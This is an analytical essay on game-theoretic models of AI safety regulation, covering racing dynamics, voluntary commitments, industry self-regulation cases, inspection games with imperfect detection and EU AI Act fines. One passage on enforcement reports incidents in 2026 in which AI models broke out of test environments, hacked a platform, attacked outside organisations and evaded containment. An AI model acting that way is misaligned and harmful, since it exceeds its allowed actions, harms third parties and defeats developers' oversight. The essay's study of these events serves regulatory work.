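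Counting harm to the public also changes the zones. Suppose the public loses ten times as much as the developer from each setback. With s at 1.5, unsafe development is better overall only if the risk is below 3%, instead of 33%. This threshold is (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h), where h is the public's loss divided by the developer's. Developers who ignore the public's losses still skip safety up to a risk of 78%. The dilemma zone therefore covers most levels of risk, which greatly weakens the argument that fines would suppress beneficial risk-taking.

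Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also takes away some or all of a safe rival's payoff. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same because the safe rival has already lost the prize and has very little payoff left to lose. The test therefore does not cover harm to the public.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that would all lose everything if any one of them caused a catastrophe. Each company considers its own losses but not its rivals'. Delay helps in this model because it gives safety research time to catch up. An illustrative calibration takes its numbers from a published scenario, not from measurements. In it, competing companies pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to research, set to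 maximise their joint payoff, lengthens this stage to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partially, and much of the benefit is lost.

Gan's calculation still leaves out losses to everyone outside the companies, so it probably understates the case for slowing down. It also suggests that checking companies' safety work is not enough by itself. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, but remained free to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

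## Voluntary commitments

Punishment strong enough to stop unsafe development in the dilemma zone would also stop it in the innovation zone, where two developers who skip safety are both better off than two who follow the rules. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They propose letting developers choose whether to promise safety, and punishing only those who break that promise.

### The over-regulation argument

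In the short race from the previous section, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 10% risk of a setback, two unsafe developers earn an average of 67.5 per round each, and two safe ones earn 50. If a regulator slows every unsafe developer from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, two unsafe developers earn only 22.5 each, and an unsafe developer loses to a safe one. Imitation then leads everyone to choose safety, and each developer earns 17.5 less per round than before the regulator stepped in. A fine large relative to the prize would have a similar effect.

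The regulator could avoid this loss by punishing only in high-risk races, but early in a technology's development it often cannot tell which races those are. Waiting for better data is also risky. Han and colleagues point to a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980, that a technology is hard to control by the time its effects are clear.

The argument is based only on the developers' payoffs. If a setback hurts the public far more than the developer, as in the previous section's example, much of what counts as over-regulation in the model would be good policy.

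### A promise that binds only if both sides make it

Before the race, each of the two developers decides whether to promise to act safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both promise. A developer that declines can skip safety without punishment. Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | Promises safety? | Behaviour in the race |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe; slows a rival that breaks its promise |
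| **Non-punishing signer** | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Always unsafe |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | Always unsafe |
| **Safe non-signer** | No | Always safe |

The next table gives the average payoff per round for three of these strategies when the risk of a setback is 60%. A punisher slows itself by 0.3 to slow a cheat by 1, which is enough for the punisher to win.

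| | Rival is a punisher | Rival is an open risk-taker | Rival is a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| **Open risk-taker** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Cheat** | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A punisher that meets an open risk-taker has no agreement to keep, so it also skips safety and both earn 30. Two punishers earn 50 each. Punishers therefore earn at least as much as open risk-takers, and more when they meet each other. If the risk is 10%, two unsafe developers earn 67.5 each while two punishers still earn 50, so open risk-takers spread instead. The switch happens at a risk of 33%, where the innovation zone ends.

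In simulations with 100 developers, open risk-takers dominated when risk was low, punishers dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers who had signed no commitment dominated at higher risk. When the risk is above 67%, a single unsafe developer among safe ones earns less than they do, so safe behavior can last without commitments. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

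Developers in the model copy whoever earned more, and past setbacks have already lowered the earnings of unsafe developers, so nobody has to estimate the risk. In a race that happens only once, developers would have to guess it, as a regulator would.

### What the result needs

Punishment works only if it slows the cheat much more than the punisher. If each loses 1 unit of speed, the punisher stops completely and the cheat still wins, though slowly. Imitation then favours cheats over punishers whenever the risk is below 60%. Han and colleagues found that when punishment was this inefficient, cheats appeared in the population and unsafe development became more common in the dilemma zone.

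Someone also has to be willing to punish cheats. When no one cheats, signers who don't punish earn the same as those who do, so they can replace the punishers by chance. Once this happens, at a risk of 60%, a cheat earns 60 from each signer it meets while signers earn 50 from each other, so cheating spreads. An outside institution avoids this problem because no competitor has to do the punishing.

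Punishers can respond only to breaches they can see, and the model assumes they see all of them. The payoffs show roughly how likely detection must be to deter cheating. At a risk of 60%, a developer that cheats among punishers earns 60 if nobody notices and nothing if they notice early, compared with 50 for keeping its promise. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 17%. At a risk of 40%, an unnoticed cheat earns 90, so the chance of detection must be at least 44%. These thresholds are modest, but detection has to come during the race, because a cheat discovered afterwards keeps the prize.

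Finally, developers need a reason to join. In this model, the reason is that a rival who signs will slow down too. A company that makes a public pledge on its own gets no such benefit. If signers stayed safe even when their rivals refused to sign, then at a risk of 60% an open risk-taker would earn 60 against them and they would earn nothing. Imitation would then favour signing only above a risk of 78%, the same threshold as for safety without any promises. The benefit of a mutual promise can also be small. Two signers each earn 20 more per round than two unsafe developers would at a risk of 60%, but only 5 more at a risk of 40%, so even a modest cost of signing could prevent an agreement.

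### Certifiers and consumers

Many real schemes rely on outside certifiers to check whether members keep their promises. In *How to achieve high-quality participation in voluntary environmental regulation*, Pan, Xu and Wang (2025) model certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. More than 557,000 organisations in China hold the certificate, but false certification is widespread. The players in the model are firms, certifiers, consumers and local governments. Local governments can subsidise certified firms and fine dishonest certifiers.

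With the paper's main numbers, meeting the standard costs a firm 6 more than making a partial effort. A certificate from an honest certifier is worth 4 to the firm and brings a subsidy of 5. If certifiers are honest, only firms that meet the standard receive this 9, which exceeds the extra cost. If certifiers sell certificates to anyone, a firm gets the same benefits whether or not it meets the standard, so it saves 6 by making only a partial effort. According to the paper's equations, when governments promote the scheme and consumers ignore it, firms improve only if more than two-thirds of certifiers are honest.

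A certifier gains 4 by cheating, because it saves 2 in costs and charges 2 more. In the equations, an active local government fines every dishonest certifier 5.5. If it caught only some of them, it would need to catch at least 73% to deter cheating. The model therefore shifts the detection problem from firms to certifiers but doesn't solve it.

Consumers matter least in the simulations because of their payoffs. Watching a firm lowers a consumer's payoff by 1 and brings compensation of 2 if the firm falls short of the standard. Watching is therefore worthwhile only while fewer than half of firms meet the standard, and consumers stop once compliance rises above that level, like the inspectors in the inspection game.

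Pan and colleagues count three stable states as successes, but in two of them every firm applies for a certificate without meeting the standard, and honest certifiers reject them all. The certificate remains meaningful in those states, but no firm has cleaned up. Counting honest certificates would not show this, just as counting published AI safety policies would not show whether firms follow them.

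### Responsible Care: promises without sanctions

The American chemical industry created a scheme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies had a shared reason to act, because an accident at one firm harmed the others. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up a self-regulatory body.

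Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how far a firm had to cut its pollution. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) evaluated the scheme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes. The study used mandatory reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry.

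Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. In one analysis, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that method depends heavily on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that membership slowed it.

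Because firms choose whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for influences on that choice that would not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, pressure on a firm's plant in New Jersey might persuade the firm to join without changing anything at its plant in Louisiana. The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. In it, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another plant owned by the same firm, an assumption that may not always hold.

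The results for accidents differ from those for pollution. Using a similar method, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. One possible explanation for the difference from pollution is that accidents are hard to hide and damage the firm's own plant, so firms have reasons to adopt good safety practices even if nobody enforces the code.

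In 2005, the association began requiring members to obtain third-party certification. If the lack of outside checks had been the main weakness, performance should have improved after that. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. These results count against relying on certifiers as heavily as Pan and colleagues recommend. But if the certifiers checked management practices instead of emissions, a firm could have passed an honest audit without polluting less.

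King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents in American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This arrangement is closer than Responsible Care to the version of Han and colleagues' model in which an institution punishes broken promises, though the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

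### The 33/50 programme: a hidden reason to join

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It invited more than 10,000 companies to join the programme, called 33/50, and about 1,300 did. A company that joined faced no penalty for missing its target or dropping out.

Releases by participants fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 43% for other companies. The difference does not show that the programme worked, because companies already planning to cut their releases may have been more likely to join. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tried to correct for this using data on 319 manufacturing firms. They estimate that participation led to cuts equal to more than 45% of participants' average releases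 in 1990, mostly in the first year.

They also found that the prospect of fewer inspections gave firms a reason to join, although the EPA had said that participants would receive no relief from normal enforcement. By 1995, participation had reduced inspections of a firm's facilities by an estimated 37%. Firms that had recently faced inspections or enforcement actions were more likely to join.

Such a reward can attract members to a voluntary scheme while weakening compliance with the law. In the running example, where a violation gains a firm 4 and the fine is 8, inspecting 60% of the time deters every violation. Cutting inspections by 37% lowers the rate to 38%, which makes violating profitable. Innes and Sam found that the firms' releases fell, so the reduced inspections did not undo the programme's benefits. An AI regulator that offered lighter scrutiny in return for a promise could still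 reward developers who did not intend to keep it.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* Among 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined the programme, a facility's own commitment was not associated with lower releases. However, a parent company's promise may also have led it to cut releases at its uncommitted facilities, and comparing them with committed facilities would miss that effect.

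An EPA working paper (2016) describes the evidence on national voluntary programmes as mixed. It also points out that comparing members with non-members can miss the effect of a regulatory threat. If companies cut pollution because they fear new regulation that would apply to everyone, non-members have the same reason to cut it, so the two groups could show no difference even though the threat was working.

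### What AI companies promised and what they disclosed

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores all 16 companies on material they had published by the end of 2024.

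The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero on it. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Early signatories tended to score higher than later ones.

A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A company that published a detailed policy and ignored it could score higher than one that followed strict rules in private. Some of the commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly use other developers' models. The scores are good evidence that the public could not tell whether companies had kept their commitments,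 but much weaker evidence that companies had broken them.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it does not compare signatories with companies that did not sign or with their own earlier behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

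At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they considered intolerable and how they would avoid them. The safety framework grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) cover similar topics. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and an independent panel of experts assigns the grades. The table shows some results from July 2026. "Existential safety" covers companies' preparations for extreme risks from future systems.

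| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C | B− | D |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | D | D− | D− | D | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− | D− | D− | D | F |
| **xAI** | D | F | D | D | F |
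| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | D− | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | F | D− | F |

The three highest-ranked companies received their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. This fits the view that publishing information is easier than preparing for extreme risks. However, the grades depend on the panel's judgement, and a lower grade may reflect higher expectations as well as worse behaviour. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

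### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

The reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that removes a promise before it becomes hard to keep can truthfully say it follows its current policy, and an auditor who checks only that policy will find no breach.

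In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that signs cannot withdraw during the race. If it could, a developer planning to cheat would withdraw just before skipping safety precautions and avoid punishment. For a company's promise to bind in the way the model requires, the company would have to give notice before weakening it, and the old version would have to apply to systems already in development.

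However, a company that gives up a pledge is not necessarily cheating. Signers in the model act safely only if their rivals also sign, so a company that drops a one-sided pledge when its competitors refuse to match it is behaving as the model's honest signers do. Distinguishing this from opportunism requires knowing whether the company's promise was conditional from the start, and whether the company would restore it if its rivals agreed to the same terms.

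AI companies' record so far does not test the model's main prediction, that commitments work when someone punishes the developers who break them. The White House commitments had no penalties and no system for monitoring compliance. They were also made to a government and did not depend on what a particular rival did. If the punishment is removed from the model, cheats do better than signers at any risk below 78%, so the model would predict many broken promises in most of the dilemma zone. The low disclosure scores are consistent with this, but also with companies keeping their promises and disclosing little about it.

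Responsible Care comes closer to a test of promises without sanctions, because researchers could compare what members promised with emissions that the law required them to report. AI has no equivalent public record. A researcher could start one by noting when each company ran its safety tests, what limits its policy set at the time, and when it released each system. The record would be informative where a system exceeded a limit and a rival was about to release a competing product, because keeping the promise would then have put the company at a disadvantage.

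## How much developers would invest in safety: detection, fines and costs in practice

In most of the models so far, a developer either follows the rules or breaks them, and an inspection finds every violation. Real developers decide how many tests to run and how much to spend on security, so two companies that break the same rule can differ greatly in how dangerous their systems are. Inspectors can also miss the problem when they examine an unsafe system. Modellers need to account for both facts before they put real numbers into the equations.

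### Inspections that miss violations

If an inspection finds a violation only some of the time, a violator's chance of paying the fine is the inspection rate multiplied by the detection probability. Compliance then pays only if

inspection rate × detection probability × fine > saving from the violation

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could save €60 million a year by skipping a required safety programme. The largest possible fine is €300 million, so for the expected fine to exceed the saving, the chance that regulators inspect the developer and find the violation in a given year has to be above 20%. If they inspected it every year, they would have to find the violation more than 20% of the time, or more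 than 40% of the time if they inspected it every other year.

The next table keeps the saving at €60 million and changes the developer's size.

| Annual turnover | Largest fine | Combined chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| **€100 million** | €15 million | No chance is enough |
| **€1 billion** | €30 million | No chance is enough |
| **€2 billion** | €60 million | Over 100%, so no chance is enough |
| **€10 billion** | €300 million | Over 20% |
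| **€50 billion** | €1.5 billion | Over 4% |

A fine that rises with turnover is therefore weakest against a small company building a powerful model, if the necessary tests cost every developer about the same. The calculation also assumes a separate fine for each year of violation. If the €10 billion developer saved €60 million in each of three years and risked only one fine at the end, the combined chance would have to exceed 60% to deter it.

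Imperfect detection also changes the regulator's side of the inspection game. If an inspection catches a violator only with probability d, the equilibrium inspection rate is g/(dp) and the violation rate is k/(dr). As before, g is the developer's gain from a violation, p is the fine, k is the cost of an inspection and r is the value of a catch to the inspector. The table uses the running example, where g is 4, p is 8, k is 2 and r is 5.

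| Detection probability | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 50% | 40% |
| **80%** | 63% | 50% |
| **60%** | 83% | 67% |
| **Below 50%** | 100% or 0% | 100% |

In this game, better detection lowers both the violation rate and the inspection rate, while a larger fine lowers only the inspection rate. Better detection has this effect because it makes each inspection a stronger deterrent to developers and more rewarding to inspectors. Money spent on better tests for dangerous abilities could therefore reduce violations where a larger fine would not.

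### A calculation with a fixed chance

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply a similar formula to India's data-protection law. In their example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and reputational damage worth 1 billion. They set the chance of these losses at 15%, which combines the chance of a breach with the chance that the regulator detects and punishes it. The expected loss is then 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Complying would still cost less than the expected loss at any chance above 2.9%.

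The authors describe these numbers as illustrative. The formula treats the chance as fixed, the assumption Tsebelis criticised, so it can't show whether the regulator would relax once companies complied. It also assumes that compliance removes the whole risk. If compliance only halved it, the threshold would double to 5.7%. The threshold is low because the penalty is 35 times the cost, compared with 5 times in the European example above.

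Darapaneni and colleagues do treat detection as imperfect when they model audits. An auditor samples 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and notices a fault in a sampled safeguard 80% of the time. One audit therefore has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 69% chance. They conclude that regulators should improve detection and target their samples rather than hire more auditors. In the formula, though, sampling 10 safeguards instead of 8 helps exactly as much as raising detection from 80% to 100%, so their advice depends on automated checks being cheap.

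The 69% figure also assumes that an audit is as likely to find a fault that earlier audits missed as it is to find a new one. If a fifth of all faults are undetectable by the auditor's method, three audits catch 63%, and no number of audits catches more than 80%. This matters more for AI, because an evaluator who doesn't know how to draw out a dangerous ability will probably miss it every year.

### Safety as an amount

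Suppose the €10 billion developer can choose how much of the safety programme to carry out, at a cost of €60 million times the square of the share completed. Half the programme then costs €15 million, and the last part is the most expensive. Suppose also that the fine is proportional to the shortfall, so a developer that completes half the programme risks a fine of €150 million instead of €300 million.

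The developer keeps investing until one more unit of safety costs as much as it saves in expected fines. If the combined chance of inspection and detection is 20%, each extra percentage point of the programme reduces the expected fine by €0.6 million. The developer stops at 50% because each point beyond that costs more than €0.6 million.

| Combined chance | Share completed, same fine for any shortfall | Share completed, proportional fine |
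|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0% | 25% |
| **15%** | 0% | 38% |
| **25%** | 100% | 63% |
| **30%** | 100% | 75% |
| **40%** | 100% | 100% |

A comply-or-not model describes the middle column, where behaviour jumps at 20%. With a proportional fine there is no jump, and weak enforcement produces some safety, but full compliance requires twice the combined chance. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the law. A flat fine would also produce that column if the chance of inspectors noticing a shortfall were proportional to its size.

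Gradual responses of this kind would help explain why better audits in Gujarat reduced pollution but barely changed the number of compliant plants.

Treating safety as an amount also removes the endless cycles of the replicator equations, at least in this example. Suppose inspections always reveal a shortfall, each inspection costs the regulator 2, and catching a shortfall is worth 5 times its size to the regulator. The regulator then gains by inspecting more when the shortfall is above 40% and less when it is below. At each inspection rate, one level of safety is cheapest for a developer. If developers move gradually towards that level, the system settles with every developer completing 60% of the programme and regulators inspecting 24% of the time. Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate to 12% but leaves the shortfall at 40%, consistent with Tsebelis's result.

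### A weak standard for the wrong company

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as an application for clinical notes (Fast Company Middle East). Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a minimum standard placed only on the company adapting the model can make the final product less safe. In their analysis, each company works out its best choice knowing how the other will respond, so the model is not evolutionary.

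In the simplest version, the upstream developer chooses a level of safety and the downstream company can add to it. Customers pay for safety, so the product's revenue equals its final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each then receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

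Suppose the regulator now requires the downstream company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product's level is already 0.50, but the rule lowers it to 0.49, because the upstream developer can now invest nothing in safety and rely on the downstream company to reach the minimum by itself. The upstream developer saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The downstream company spends 0.2401 to receive 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit.

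A weaker standard reduces safety more. With an equal split, the upstream developer adds nothing under any downstream-only standard between 0.375 and 0.5, so a standard of 0.38 cuts safety by 24%. The table gives results from the model's equations for several rules.

| Rule | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Total safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
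| **Downstream must reach 0.38** | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| **Downstream must reach 0.49** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| **Downstream must reach 1** | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| **Upstream must reach 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| **Upstream must reach 0.5, downstream 1** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Standards for both companies raise safety and both payoffs. Without regulation, each company ignores the revenue that its own safety work brings to the other, so both invest too little. Neither can trust the other's promise to invest more, but the law makes such a promise binding. A strict downstream-only standard also doubles safety, but it gives the upstream developer more than twice its unregulated payoff and leaves the downstream company with no payoff. Upstream developers therefore have a reason to lobby for rules on how customers use AI instead of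 on the models.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version, some weak downstream standard backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as both receive some. In a later version of the paper, where companies invest in performance as well as safety, they find that weak standards can backfire whenever both companies would invest in both without regulation. A rule on the upstream developer alone never backfires in their model.

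In this model, penalties are strict enough that everyone obeys the rules, so the regulated company's compliance rate is 100% even though the product becomes less safe. The three-population model of Alalawi and colleagues cannot show this effect because it has only one kind of developer, with two options. A modeller could add downstream companies as a fourth population, but would also have to let companies choose how much safety to provide, rather than just yes or no.

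The result holds only if customers are willing to pay for some safety, since a product that starts with none cannot lose any, and if the downstream company can make up for whatever the upstream developer leaves out. A downstream company may be able to add missing filters to a medical application, but it cannot stop a model from escaping during the upstream developer's own tests. A downstream standard would have no direct effect on dangers of that kind, and only a rule on the upstream developer would help.

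### The cost of safety and the value of speed

The saving in these formulas is smaller than a company's safety budget, because a company would do some safety work without a rule. Some tests improve the product, and others protect the company from lawsuits. Even if developers published their safety spending, using the total would overestimate the gain from a violation. The right figure is what the rule adds to the company's costs for staff, computing power, outside auditors and delay. A regulator could request the first three from the company's records.

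The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If a new model would bring in a tenth of the developer's €10 billion annual turnover, a three-week delay postpones about €58 million in sales. The lost profit is much smaller than that if customers wait, but may be larger if a rival wins them permanently.

The race model of Han and colleagues requires the ratio of an unsafe developer's speed to a safe one's, which could be roughly estimated from project schedules. If a six-month development cycle includes one month of safety work that cannot overlap with other work, skipping it makes the developer 1.2 times as fast. In a short race between two developers, imitation then favours safety when the risk of a setback exceeds 72%. If half of that month can overlap with other work, the ratio is 1.09 and the threshold is 69%, so a two-week error in the schedule barely changes the prediction. The value of finishing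 first is much more uncertain, and it determines how large a fine has to be to matter.

### Fines and the reach of the law

The law sets only a maximum fine, and actual fines may be lower. In the European example, if fines averaged €60 million, a fifth of the maximum, they would only cancel out the developer's €60 million saving, even if every violation were detected. American state laws have lower maximums. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of that size would deter a developer from seeking the same saving only if a court counted dozens of separate violations, or if the damage to the developer's reputation were far larger than the fine.

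The first European cases may show how close actual fines come to the ceiling. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

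These cases show that the formula must also include the chance that a known violation leads to a fine. The AI Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but that legal experts doubt the Act covers internal research. If half of the violations that inspectors find lead to fines, the combined chance of inspection and detection in the European example has to exceed 40% instead of 20%. If the exemption covers all internal testing, inspection cannot deter violations there.

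### Inspection and detection

A modeller should count an information request as an inspection only if officials check the answers against something the company does not control. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The two companies involved had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

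The European cases followed incidents that were already public, which suggests that regulators there act on evidence of a problem. If every covered developer instead faces a regular mandatory audit, the inspection rate is fixed, as in Becker's calculation. TechSpective's *Why AI Will Humble Regulators* reports that Illinois adopted audit requirements for the largest developers in July 2026. A modeller can learn which kind of enforcement a regulator uses from its statute and its records of past inspections.

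The incidents of summer 2026 are weak evidence of how well inspectors detect violations, because the organisations involved announced them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly and also reported it to the AI Office. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the same period. These announcements give a minimum number of failures, but nobody can calculate a detection probability from them without knowing how many other failures occurred.

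Penalties could also discourage developers from reporting their own violations. Suppose a developer discovers a violation and thinks there is a 20% chance that others will find it, which would lead to a €300 million fine. The expected fine for staying silent is €60 million, so the developer will report the violation only if the fine for doing so is lower than that, a discount of more than 80%. A regulator that relies on self-reports would have to offer such a discount or make concealment riskier.

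Regulators could measure how often auditors find faults by giving them models with planted ones. If auditors found the fault in 12 of 20 such models, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If regulators inspected 40% of models, the overall chance of detection would be 24%, just above the threshold in the European example, but the interval would run from 14% to 32%. Twenty trials would be too few to tell whether a €300 million fine deters the violation. Planted faults might also be easier to find than real ones.

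Two independent audits of the same system give another estimate of the detection probability. If one team finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which again suggests a detection probability of 60%. This estimate is too high if both teams miss the same difficult faults.

### The regulator's reward

Commission fines normally go to the EU's general budget, so the AI Office gains no revenue from catching violators. Models in which the inspector keeps the fine, such as Wang and Shi's, would therefore overstate the effect of larger fines in the EU. The AI Office benefits instead from preventing harm, avoiding blame and earning a reputation for competence, which have no set monetary value.

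A modeller could infer the reward for a catch from developers' behaviour. If detection is 60% and random audits suggest that 40% of developers break a rule, the formula k/(dr) implies a reward of about 4.2 times the cost of an inspection. This assumes the inspection game is correct, so testing the game would require separate data, preferably collected after the cost of inspections changes.

### Varying all the parameters together

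Most of these numbers will remain uncertain for years, so a useful model has to show which conclusions hold across the plausible values. Many papers change one parameter at a time, which can make an important parameter look irrelevant.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* models a government that earns a return when companies produce accurate information and users adopt it. Varying this return in the simulations has no effect on the government's willingness to regulate. According to the paper, this is because companies in those simulations produce false information and users reject it, so the equations multiply the return by zero. Suppose the reward for accurate companies also rose from 2 to 10, and regulation cost 7. The combination of accurate information, adoption and regulation would then be stable at a return of 4 but not at a return of 2.

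The inspection game with imperfect detection shows the same problem for AI safety. The violation rate averages k/(dr), where k is the cost of an inspection, d is the probability that an inspection detects a violation, and r is the regulator's reward for detecting one. This holds only if dr exceeds k and the regulator can inspect often enough for the expected fine to exceed the developer's gain from a violation. If either condition fails, every developer violates the rules.

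The next table gives three illustrative values for each of six parameters. The developer's gain from violating the rules is the safety cost it saves plus the value of the extra speed. With every parameter at its middle value, violations average 42%. The third column gives the results of changing one parameter at a time. The last column uses all 729 combinations of values and gives the share in which every developer violates the rules.

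| Parameter | Low, middle and high values | Violation rate if only this changes | Combinations in which every developer violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety cost saved** | €20m, €40m, €60m | 42%, 42%, 42% | 16%, 25%, 38% |
| **Value of extra speed** | €0, €20m, €40m | 42%, 42%, 42% | 16%, 25%, 38% |
| **Fine** | €150m, €225m, €300m | 42%, 42%, 42% | 45%, 21%, 14% |
| **Highest possible inspection rate** | 60%, 80%, 100% | 42%, 42%, 42% | 37%, 24%, 18% |
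| **Detection probability** | 40%, 60%, 80% | 63%, 42%, 31% | 61%, 14%, 5% |
| **Regulator's reward ÷ cost of an inspection** | 2, 4, 6 | 83%, 42%, 28% | 40%, 20%, 20% |

Across all combinations of parameter values, universal violation occurs 27% of the time, and fines, safety costs, speed and inspection capacity all affect how often. If only one parameter is changed at a time while the others stay at their middle values, universal violation never occurs and these four parameters appear to have no effect on violations. For example, a low fine is harmless when everything else is at its middle value, but not when detection is also poor or the gain from a violation is large. The middle values also give too favourable a picture, since the average violation rate over all combinations is 60%.

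Detection has the largest effect on universal violation because it appears in both conditions. Poor detection makes violations less risky for developers and inspections less worthwhile for regulators. A regulator with a limited research budget therefore has reason to measure detection before refining estimates of safety costs.

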